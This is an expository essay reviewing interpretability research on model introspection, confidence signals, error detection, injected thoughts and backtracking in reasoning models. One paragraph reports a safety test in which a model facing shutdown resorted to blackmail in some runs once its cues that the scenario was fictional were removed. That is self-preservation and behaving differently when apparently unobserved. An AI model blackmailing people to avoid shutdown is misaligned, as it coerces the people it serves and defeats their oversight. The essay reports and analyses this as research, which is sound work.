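When the model was instructed to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn. The same happened in conversations where the assistant had gradually drifted out of character. These words didn't rank high when the model played its usual role, or in the base model. However, the instructions and the earlier replies were in the text, so the model could have recognized fiction from the text without monitoring its own processing.

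Another experiment depended more on the model's own dispositions. The researchers found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space right after that choice. It was much weaker in the base model, and when the reply began with a factual error or a choice that didn't suit some other person.

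This looks like a conflict between the reply and the model's preferences, but in 88 percent of cases the model still went on to argue for the option it had rejected. When the reply began with a factual error or an unsuitable choice for someone else, the model defended it only 3 percent of the time and otherwise almost always corrected itself or stopped. If "BUT" reflects monitoring, that monitoring gave the model little control over the rest of its reply.

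In the third experiment, the text gave no sign of what the model was supposed to be monitoring. The researchers told it not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept appeared in the J-space, often along with "damn" or words beginning with "fail". Over 40 concepts, the "fail" words appeared in 93 percent of trials and "damn" in 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent for the base model. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

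Anthropic's summary describes this as the model seeming to notice that its control has failed. The paper is more cautious, because the researchers didn't show that the failure caused these words. The instruction alone might have caused them, since being told not to think of something suggests that one will fail. The model failed to suppress the concept on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful trials to compare with the failures. A better test would remove the concept from the J-space while keeping the instruction, and check whether "damn" disappears too.

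### A medium or a meta level

Making information available to many processes doesn't create a meta level, although a meta level could use the J-space to share information. "Spider" in the J-space, for example, represents an animal, not the model's own search. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the contents of the J-space are higher-order, meaning that they represent the model's other representations, or only first-order information in a more accessible form. Words for mental acts, such as "thinking" and "focused", appear there but aren't the norm. Some theories describe a higher-order representation as a pointer that marks how reliable another state is, whereas the J-space mostly restates the content in words.

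A meta level could use this medium if one process wrote an assessment of the model's own processing there and another process acted on it. There is good evidence that the model acts on assessments in the J-space. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-space as it reads the emails. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but when the researchers removed these words, it did so in 13. This assessment influenced the model's behavior, but it was about the situation rather than the model itself. "BUT" and "damn" may concern the model itself, but they have no demonstrated effect on its behavior.

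An experiment inspired by Dehaene and Naccache comes closer to testing control over the model's own output. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country, France, or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but it said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. So the model uses this early representation to suppress an answer it would otherwise give. The representation may capture only what the passage implies, though, rather than what the model is about to say.

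Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space provides global availability, but they consider the evidence for self-monitoring preliminary. They describe autonomous recurrent activity as "largely absent". Unlike a brain, which stays active without any stimulus, a transformer runs only in response to input. As partial substitutes for recurrence, they note that successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and that each emitted token can affect later passes.

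They also ask for tests of whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. Such tests would be more informative than the word "damn", because researchers can check a confidence signal against the facts. If the signal were low when the model answered "Sydney" and high when it answered "Canberra", they could alter the signal and see whether the model changed its answer. Other experiments have found confidence encoded at later token positions, but they used different methods, so they don't show whether it belongs to this workspace.

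### Models that reuse their layers

If loops were essential for a workspace, models that have them should differ sharply from models that don't. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, with two looped ones. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, and its developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 has two ordinary layers, then a core of four layers that ran 16 times in this study, then two more ordinary layers. The core receives the encoded input again on every run, and the developers trained the model to predict the next token only at its final output.

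Wang and Reid unrolled the models by treating each run of a layer as a separate layer, then applied the Jacobian lens. They found a workspace in all three models, but access to it differed.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer runs per forward pass | 64 | 192 | 68 |
| Swapping the item the model has in mind puts the new item among its top five answers | 69% | 80% | 98% |
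| Swapping an intermediate concept changes the answer to match | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| An injected concept becomes the model's top answer when asked what was injected | 0% | 31% | 0% |

Ouro rebuilds the contents of its workspace in every loop. When it is given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, its workspace contains "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept in the second loop only, the answer changed in 21 percent of trials, and when they repeated the swap in loops two to four, it changed in 38 percent. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of the second loop but had fallen to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer had returned to first.

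In Huginn, a concept that appears in the second or third run of the core stays readable until the last. Huginn keeps recomputing the answer from the repeated input rather than holding it in memory, so this persistence only looks like the sustained activity of a workspace in the brain. Cutting off that input from the eighth run on worsened the answer's typical rank from 11 to 2,749 within one run, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. Switching to the input of a different prompt partway through changed the final answer to match the new prompt in all 30 tests.

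Loops didn't produce sharper ignition either. In Qwen, the switch between two blended concepts spanned about a tenth of the range of blends, while in Ouro it spanned more than half. Wang and Reid found no such switch in Huginn within the layers they could read. In a version of Ouro with further training on reasoning, the switch spanned only a fifth of the range, so at least some of the difference comes from training.

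The result for injected concepts is closest to introspection. Wang and Reid note that Ouro, the only model they tested that reported injected concepts, is also the only one with explicit training at the end of each loop. But such training can't be necessary, because Gemma 3 27B can name injected concepts and has no loops. The study also used only one base model of each kind, and these differed in size and training, so it can't isolate the effect of the loops. The test measures only whether a model can name an injected concept, not whether it can detect the injection.

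None of the study's eleven kinds of experiment tested confidence or error detection. The lens could also miss a monitor. Wang and Reid argue that it can't detect information that isn't influencing the next token, such as a word the model is only holding in mind. Their claim is probably too strong, since Gurnee and colleagues could read "orange" in Claude's J-space while it thought about citrus fruit and copied a sentence about a painting. But the lens could still miss a monitor whose assessment had no single-word name, or no route to the model's output.

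Ouro's return to its original answer shows why a loop isn't enough for a meta level. A later loop could produce this apparent correction by working out the answer again from the text, without comparing it to the altered answer or representing that anything went wrong. In that case, it would overwrite a correct answer just as readily if the new computation led to a wrong one. To find out whether Ouro monitors itself, researchers would have to look for a signal of conflict between the two answers and test whether removing that signal stops the recovery.

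## Evaluations of an answer stored at later token positions

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* ran this kind of test on Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer. It located a confidence signal, altered it, and measured how the model's ratings of its own answers changed. The signal appears at the post-answer position, the first token position after a completed answer. The model has not yet written anything about how good the answer is, so the signal can reach a later rating only through the key-value cache.

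The study compares two explanations of how a model produces a confidence rating. The model might work out the rating from the question and the answer only when it has to give one. Or it might evaluate each answer as soon as it finishes it, store the result, and look it up if a rating is needed.

The order of the prompt lets us tell these apart. The prompt contains a trivia question, an answer that Gemma gave in an earlier run, and a line break, followed by instructions to rate confidence in the answer using one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with a colon, after which Gemma has to name the class. The line break is the post-answer position, and we call the final colon the rating position. Because of the causal mask, nothing at the line break can depend on the instructions that follow it, so a confidence signal there must come from an evaluation that the model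 made before the request for a rating.

Gemma answered 77 percent of the questions correctly. It rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71 percent of the time, or 0.71. The studies below often use this measure, which is 0.5 for a signal no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

### From the answer to the rating

In the first experiment, the researchers steered Gemma with a confidence vector, which they computed by subtracting its average activations over the 25 lowest-rated answers from its average over the 25 highest-rated. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding the vector at the post-answer position raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the rating position, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the position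 right after the line break had no effect.

The patching experiment replaced the tokens of the answer with an average over many other answers, which lowered the ratings to the lowest class. It then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the post-answer position at layer 25 recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next position recovered none. Restoring the rating position recovered nearly all of it in the late layers, but this is less informative because the model outputs the rating directly from that position.

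These results leave open whether the post-answer state represents confidence or just the answer, from which later layers could work out how confident to be. To separate the two, the researchers swapped post-answer states between questions. Gemma's confidence rating for a highly rated question fell when they swapped in the state from a low-rated question, but didn't show this drop when the state came from another highly rated question. Swapping a state from a highly rated question into a low-rated one raised the rating. The two highly rated questions and their answers had nothing in common except the level of confidence, so the swap must have carried over confidence rather than content.

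The last experiment blocked attention through one connection at a time, across 12 neighboring layers, to trace the route. It used the shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating position reading the question and the answer | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Rating position reading a control position | about 10% | no clear peak |
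| Rating position reading the post-answer position | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Post-answer position reading the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

The post-answer position therefore gathers information from the answer at about layers 22 to 28, and the rating position retrieves it at about layers 30 to 36. The architecture requires this order, which leaves about half of Gemma's 62 layers to turn the stored evaluation into a digit. Cutting the rating position off from the question and the answer had no more effect than the control, which is strong evidence against the idea that the model computes its confidence only when producing a rating.

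Information from the answer can also reach the rating through positions other than the post-answer position. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct connection between the two positions had no effect, probably because information can travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them. Blocking every later position from reading the post-answer position changed 20 percent of the ratings. Blocking every position from reading the last token of the answer changed 50 percent, but only 20 percent changed when the post-answer position alone could still read it. The post-answer position can thus pass on much of the information that later positions use.

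The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping the post-answer state still affected the ratings, but replacing that state with an average did not, apparently because the written reasoning carried the same information.

### What the stored state adds to token probabilities

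If the stored state only summarized the probabilities of the answer's tokens, it would be a first-order signal. The researchers tested this with six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the minimum and the first token's probability. Together these explained 10 percent of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The post-answer state at layer 40 explained another 38 percent.

Steering, patching and averaging at the position just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first token, all left the ratings unchanged. Probes could read some information about confidence there, but the rating didn't seem to depend on it.

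The extra 38 percent could reflect a bias added by the stored state, such as higher confidence about familiar topics, rather than better evidence about whether the answer is right. Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with a score of 0.75 against 0.71. If the stored state is instead a useful second-order evaluation, it should help the model detect its own errors.

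### Detecting errors and correcting them

Kumaran and colleagues tested this by showing Gemma 7,227 of its own answers and asking whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98 percent of the right answers, but also 68 percent of the wrong ones. A standard way to separate the ability to tell answers apart from a general tendency to say yes is the measure

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

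where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however often it says yes. The rounded shares give 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6, and the study reports 1.67. Gemma can therefore distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but it says yes so readily that it misses two thirds of its errors.

Token probabilities can't explain which of its wrong answers Gemma catches. Among those answers, they predicted Gemma's rejections no better than chance, with a score of 0.48, while its stated confidence scored 0.74 and a probe on the post-answer state at layer 30 scored 0.96. The prompt asked Gemma to check the answer only after that position, so the model had largely settled its verdict before it was asked for one. The probe was predicting this verdict rather than the answer's correctness, since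 its output had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma preferred "yes" to "no" and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

In a further test on 1,000 questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with an average, which cut d′ for error detection from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer state at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, so the stored state is enough to support most of the model's error detection. It isn't necessary, though, because replacing that state alone with an average had no effect at any layer.

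The explanation seems to be that the last token of the answer holds a second copy of the evaluation. Averaging out that token's state at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and averaging out the state at the post-answer position as well reduced it to 0.31. This makes it hard to show that the evaluation is functionally separate from the answer, because disabling the post-answer position alone doesn't remove the evaluation, and also disabling the last answer token damages the model's representation of the answer.

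Gemma then had a second try at each question, and its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. It changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of those it had accepted. In both groups, about a third of the changes produced the right answer. The verdict therefore affected whether the model revised an answer but had little effect on whether the revision was correct.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the improvement to the evaluation, because the software always picked the most probable token, so the second answers didn't benefit from random variation. But the first prompt required Gemma to answer without any reasoning, while the second had no such rule, and many of the second answers contained reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working through the question in writing.

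The study also tested whether the stored state indicates which errors the model can fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe on the post-answer state predicted successful corrections with a score of 0.614. A combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict scored 0.475, no better than chance. The corresponding scores for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.68 and 0.58. The state therefore contains a little information about whether the model can fix an error, and that information is missing from the model's ratings and verdicts.

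### Confidence and the decision to answer

The clearest test of control is whether a model's confidence determines if it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 57 percent of the questions. It got 69 percent of the rest right, compared with 64 percent when it had to answer every question.

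The researchers estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options in a first round, where it could not decline to answer. This estimate was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it would later decline a question as the question's difficulty was. At a confidence of about 77 percent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline. When the researchers told it to decline below a stated level of confidence, it declined more often as they raised that level, but its first-round confidence still affected its choice about as much as the instruction did.

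To show that confidence causes the decision, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector. Gemma declined 66.5 percent of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0 percent under the strongest push toward high confidence. The effect was largest at layer 31. They estimated that 67 percent of the effect came from a change in confidence and 26 percent from a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

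This effect is less impressive than its size suggests, because the researchers' definition of confidence already includes the decision to answer or decline. They built the vector by comparing two sets of questions. In one set, Gemma was much more likely to give its best answer than to decline, and in the other it was only slightly more likely to. The vector may therefore represent a tendency to answer as well as confidence in an answer. The researchers also measured the change in confidence as a shift in probability from declining to the best answer. The software picks the most probable option, so this shift almost determines whether the model declines.

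Steering wasn't very selective either. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. The additional answers were right about 51 percent of the time, so the questions Gemma had declined were only slightly harder than the ones it had answered.

Another result is better evidence of a second-order evaluation. In a separate run, the models saw their own first-round answers and rated their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the option probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, they still helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the option probabilities. Declining therefore seems to depend on something that the ratings capture and the option probabilities miss. The result is a correlation, though,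 so it doesn't show that the process behind the ratings also controls the decision.

The two confidence signals in Gemma also occur at different token positions. The researchers steered the decision to decline at the last position before the answer. Steering at that kind of position had no effect on the ratings of finished answers. These results are compatible because the model has to decide whether to answer before a post-answer position exists. The evidence for control therefore concerns an evaluation of possible answers within one forward pass, and it may not apply to the evaluation that the model stores after a finished answer.

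### Judging a text or monitoring a process

The main objection to treating the stored evaluation as monitoring is that it doesn't depend on who produced the answer. Suppose Gemma answers "Canberra", and in another conversation a user types the same question and the same answer. If all the preceding text is identical, the activations at the post-answer position are identical too, because a forward pass depends only on its input. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* relies on this in its main experiments, which supply the answer in the prompt instead of having the model generate it. The stored evaluation may therefore reflect how well the text answers the question, without monitoring the process that produced it.

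An evaluation could still monitor the model's own search even though the states are identical whether the user or the model wrote the answer. When a user supplies the answer, the model still processes the question and the position just before the answer, so it computes which answer it would give. That computation leaves the same activations in the cache as if the model had written the answer itself. If the user typed "Sydney" where the model favored "Canberra", a later position could compare the two and register a conflict. An evaluation monitors the search only if it uses these traces, rather than just the question and the finished answer.

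The available evidence suggests that the evaluation doesn't use the state of the search. If it did, changing the activations just before the answer should have changed the ratings, and it didn't. This test isn't conclusive, because the search leaves traces at other positions too. In an answer of several tokens, for example, the model also selects the next token at every token but the last. But we would most expect a monitor of the search to read from the position just before the answer.

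Kumaran and colleagues provide further evidence from answers that Gemma didn't write. They had another model produce three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions: one plausible, one clearly wrong and one unrelated to the question. They presented each to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31 percent of the plausible answers, 11 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 2 percent of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers under the same label. Its sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.78 for its own answers to 2.57 for the plausible ones and 5.08 for the unrelated ones.

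Gemma is therefore better at finding other people's mistakes than its own. A model's errors look right given the information it has, so an evaluator that uses the same information will tend to accept them. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the signals behind the answer and the evaluation are correlated. Monitoring its own search should have helped Gemma evaluate its own answers, but this correlation outweighed any such advantage.

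Gemma also seems to use the same stored signal to judge its own answers and the clearly wrong ones. A probe that Kumaran and colleagues trained on its verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts about the wrong ones, with a score of 0.84. The evaluator can still be second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense. But a meta level in Nelson and Narens's sense would need a model of how the search for "Canberra" went, and a judgment of how well "Canberra" fits the question isn't one.

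### Whether the model meant to say a word

For some other judgments, models do consult their earlier internal states. Lindsey showed this by giving Claude models a sentence, asking for the first word that came to mind, and replacing their reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether they had meant to say it, they usually replied that it was an accident.

They could reach this verdict in two ways. A model could recompute from the text what it would have said and find that "bread" is an unlikely reply, or it could look up what it had been preparing to say. To distinguish these, Lindsey left the text unchanged and injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then became much more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

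When Lindsey injected the same vector after the reply, while he was asking whether the word was intentional, there was no similar effect. So the concept has to be present before the reply, where an intention to say the word would be, and activating the concept of bread afterward isn't enough to make the model accept the word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text.

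This is direct evidence that a later judgment about the model's own output can depend on earlier internal states. It's less clear what those states represent. An injection before the reply could create something like an intention to say "bread". It could also make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that a fresh estimate of the likely reply would favor that word. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a model can reproduce words while associating them with something new. Lindsey describes a spectrum between starting again from the text and looking up an intention, since the model can read any stage of processing in between.

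The effect was strongest for injections into layers slightly past the middle of the model. Injections about two thirds of the way up had no effect, although they worked best when the model was asked to detect injected thoughts. This suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms. It also means we can't assume that a model that checks its intentions this way also consults the earlier search when it rates its confidence.

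### Injections confined to an earlier turn

In most experiments on injected thoughts, the injection continues while the model replies, so the model could be responding to an ongoing disturbance. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* describes an experiment that rules this out. It injects a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, only while the model processes the first message and a fixed, empty reply. The injection stops before the model processes a second message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought. The text of the conversation up to that point is the same with or without the injection, so any difference in the response must come from the keys and values cached during the injection.

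Injecting a vector for "cat" raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" only from 0.15 to 0.52 percent. Someone who read only the model's replies would almost never notice this. But when the first message also explained how a transformer could detect an injection, the injection raised the probability from 0.76 to 53 percent. With the injection, the probability was 4 percent when meaningless filler text of the same length replaced the explanation, and 22 percent when the explanation gave the wrong location for the injection.

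*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) extended this to nine concepts and 24 versions of the prompt. Injections raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent without the explanation and from 0.8 to 39.9 percent with it.

The injections changed the model's answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, so they didn't simply make it more likely to say yes. Across 16 of the prompts, the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 points on average, compared with 0.24 points for random vectors of the same length. But answers to questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they moved more than answers to the question about injections. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift in answers to questions the model is unsure about.

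The cache also held information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and had it pick one. With the explanation in the prompt, the probabilities it assigned in a late layer carried 1.05 bits about the right concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model correctly identified "programming" and "truth" more than 95 percent of the time, partly because it also favored them when the concept was something else, and it almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

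Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities. The injections were in layers 21 to 42, but "yes" became more probable only from about layer 48. It peaked at around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The drop resembles the default "no" in Gemma's circuit for injected thoughts, though the researchers didn't test whether the mechanism is the same. The middle-layer readings need some caution, because experiments reported on vgel.me showed a smaller rise toward "yes" there even without an injection.

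### What the cache makes possible

The explanation in the prompt summarizes an argument by a writer known as janus. Information can move up the layers and across positions in any order, so an earlier internal state can reach a later computation by an enormous number of paths. Janus concludes that people who say language models can't introspect on their earlier states, even in principle, are wrong about the architecture.

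This is correct as a reply to that claim, and the injection experiments confirm that a later position can use differences in the cache that aren't in the text. But more paths don't remove the limit that the number of layers sets on each one, and a path's existence doesn't mean the model has learned in training to send information about its own processing along it.

The results with other prompts make it doubtful that the explanation helped by teaching the model where to look. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50 percent. With the explanation, the model scored 70 percent when the prompt correctly described the injection and 84 percent when it falsely claimed that someone had retrained the model's weights. The model also scored 84 percent when the prompt asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient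 and otherwise contained only filler text.

The explanation had the opposite effect in Llama 3.3 70B, lowering accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, largely because the false alarm rate on trials without an injection rose to 97 percent. The prompt therefore more likely changes how readily a model denies having such states, which fits the late drop in the probability of "yes".

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim to have found a process that monitors the model's own states. The injected concept may persist in the cache, and later layers may read it like any other content. The question about a salient concept is especially easy to answer this way, since a strong representation of cats makes cats salient whether or not the model represents that state as its own. The study also didn't test whether the model can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues found that other models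 couldn't do this reliably.

The experiment shows that two identical texts can lead to different reports when the cached states differ. But in ordinary use, identical texts produce identical states, so a report can reflect the model's processing only as far as later layers read the traces that this processing leaves. Neither these injections nor Lindsey's altered the search for a factual answer. The Qwen experiments involved no such search, because the first turn contained only the researcher's message and an empty pair of brackets.

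## The loop through emitted tokens as a meta level

A model that reasons in writing puts much of its search for an answer into the text, where later passes can read it. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might write that the capital is Sydney, then "Wait", then that Sydney is only the largest city and parliament sits in Canberra. One pass produced "Sydney", a later pass read and evaluated it, and the word "Wait" redirected the search. This looks like both monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense.

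The token loop lets a model do two things that it can't do in a single pass. First, it can use all its layers to assess an answer it has already produced. A 60-layer model that settles on "Canberra" only at layer 52 has too few layers left to assess the answer in the same pass, but once the word is in the text, the next pass can use all 60. Second, it can repeat earlier work. The model can't send a doubtful result back through the lower layers within a pass, but it can write that it should reconsider, and the next passes then search again from layer 1 with the failed attempt in the context.

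### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved the limit on what a single pass can compute, also studied how written steps extend it, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). "Chain of thought" usually means reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, for example ten steps for a thousand tokens and eleven for two thousand, the model gains little. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, it still can't tell in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

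If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, the model can track five cups through any number of swaps, which most theorists think a single pass can't do. It writes down the arrangement after each swap, so each pass needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that a transformer of fixed depth with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate, and later passes look it up as needed.

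*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports Merrill and Sabharwal's result that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve under the same kind of limit on steps. With no limit on steps, transformers can simulate any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), because the text can serve as the program's memory.

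This applies to monitors too. A model that writes down a suspicion score can keep updating it over many more steps than the layers of a single pass allow, although the proofs don't show that training produces the necessary weights.

### Depth and bandwidth

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so if it emits 100 tokens, its longest chain of computation can run through 62 · 100 = 6,200 layers. But each token carries little information back to layer 1. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and log₂ 262,000 is about 18, so a token carries at most about 18 bits. The residual stream at one position holds 5,376 numbers, or 86,016 bits at 16 bits each. All 100 tokens together carry at most about 1,800 bits, roughly 2 percent as many. They usually carry much less, because context makes most tokens easy to predict.

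Eighteen bits are enough to encode a verdict. "Right" or "wrong" takes one bit, a rating on a ten-point scale takes 3.3, and the order of five cups takes 6.9. But the token doesn't record the basis for the verdict. At layer 1, "Canberra" looks the same whether the model chose it with a probability of 51 or 99 percent. A later pass can recover that difference only from the key-value cache, and only in layers above the one that computed it.

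The token also carries one piece of information that the cached states lack. Software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If "Canberra" has a probability of 70 percent and "Sydney" 25 percent, it will pick "Sydney" one time in four. The pass doesn't determine this choice, so the choice reaches later passes only through the token. Later passes can then compare the token with the cached preference for "Canberra". Even a first-order signal can detect this kind of error, because the software picked a token that the signal didn't rank highest.

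### What triggers backtracking

A model backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tries another. Backtracking is common in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the best-known. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models by training them to imitate its written reasoning.

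Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the trigger in one of these smaller models, which DeepSeek built from Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked in 300 pieces of reasoning. They averaged the model's activations shortly before those places and subtracted its average activations across all the reasoning. When they added the resulting vector at layer 10 of 32, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" more often. The most effective vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

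The researchers also computed a vector from the base model as it processed the same texts. It pointed in a similar direction and worked about as well in the reasoning model, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and the later training seems to connect that representation to backtracking itself.

It isn't clear what this direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so it isn't just the model preparing to write that word. But it is present in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that they found only part of what triggers backtracking. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often. The model may respond to disturbances in its activations, or the word may simply be easy to trigger.

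Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the same model at the token just before "wait". Out of 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Steering with individual features made the model start over, express uncertainty or conclude its reasoning. They then tested four features on 100 mathematics problems, of which the model had solved 81 without steering. Steering with any of the four lengthened the reasoning, by 21 to 45 percent. The model solved 79 to 84 problems with three of them and only 61 with the fourth. More reconsidering didn't clearly lead to more correct answers.

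*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tracked activations through 146 episodes in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted off topic, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the topic. Features associated with self-correction were active throughout the off-topic passage. Features associated with admitting a mistake stayed low at first, rose as the correction approached, and peaked shortly after it began. We would expect this if the model registered a problem some time before it acted. But the model recovered in all 146 episodes, so we can't tell from them whether these signals are weaker when it fails to recover.

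A "wait" also doesn't always mean the model suspects an error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked how probable the answer was at each point in the reasoning and found that many uses of "wait" occur near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, the word typically introduces a new approach, while after it the model is usually double-checking an answer it has already reached.

### Learning when to turn back

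To backtrack, a model must be able to reconsider and must have some way of determining when to do it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the two. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and trained a vector to steer the base model toward each kind. Then they let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models favored different next tokens, they identified the kind of step most active in the reasoning model and added the matching vector to the base model.

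The results depended on how developers had trained the reasoning model. For models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts produce correct answers, the combination recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base and the reasoning model. It did so while steering only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The largest base model solved 69.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, the combination 95.5 percent and the reasoning model 97.2 percent. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two pairs of models tested this way.

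For distilled models, the combination recovered only 11 percent of the gap on average, and none of it overall for the model Ward and colleagues studied. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This fits the finding that the base version of Ward's model contains a signal that precedes backtracking but doesn't backtrack in response to it.

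In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the control of reasoning is partly separable from the reasoning steps. But the timing comes from an entire second model, which reads every token and helps set the steering strength, so the experiment doesn't isolate a small controller inside the reasoning model. It also doesn't show whether the timing depends on how the reasoning is going or on habits such as checking after every result.

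### Whether the loop or the pass decides

The software is unlikely to pick "Wait" unless a forward pass has made it probable, so the decision to backtrack normally happens within a pass. The loop supplies the text that the pass evaluates. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) shows this division of labor in a model trained on one puzzle, combining given numbers to reach a target. When the model has just written a correct result, 33 of its 576 attention heads, most of them in the lower half of the layers, direct at least a tenth of their attention to the target in the prompt. Disabling such heads can stop the model from verifying its solution.

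The check in this puzzle needs only the written result and the target, but in open-ended reasoning a pass could also use unwritten traces of the search. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that backtracking may use the kind of evaluation that Gemma stores after an answer, but they didn't test this. The signals that precede "wait" don't show whether a pass uses such traces either, because the faulty step is often already in the text when the signals appear.

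Once "Wait" is in the text, however, it influences every later pass, whatever put it there. In a technique called budget forcing, software appends "Wait" to the reasoning when the model hasn't chosen to reconsider. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study obtained notable gains this way, though longer reasoning doesn't help consistently. The decision to reconsider can therefore come from a single pass, and the loop then carries it out over many later passes.

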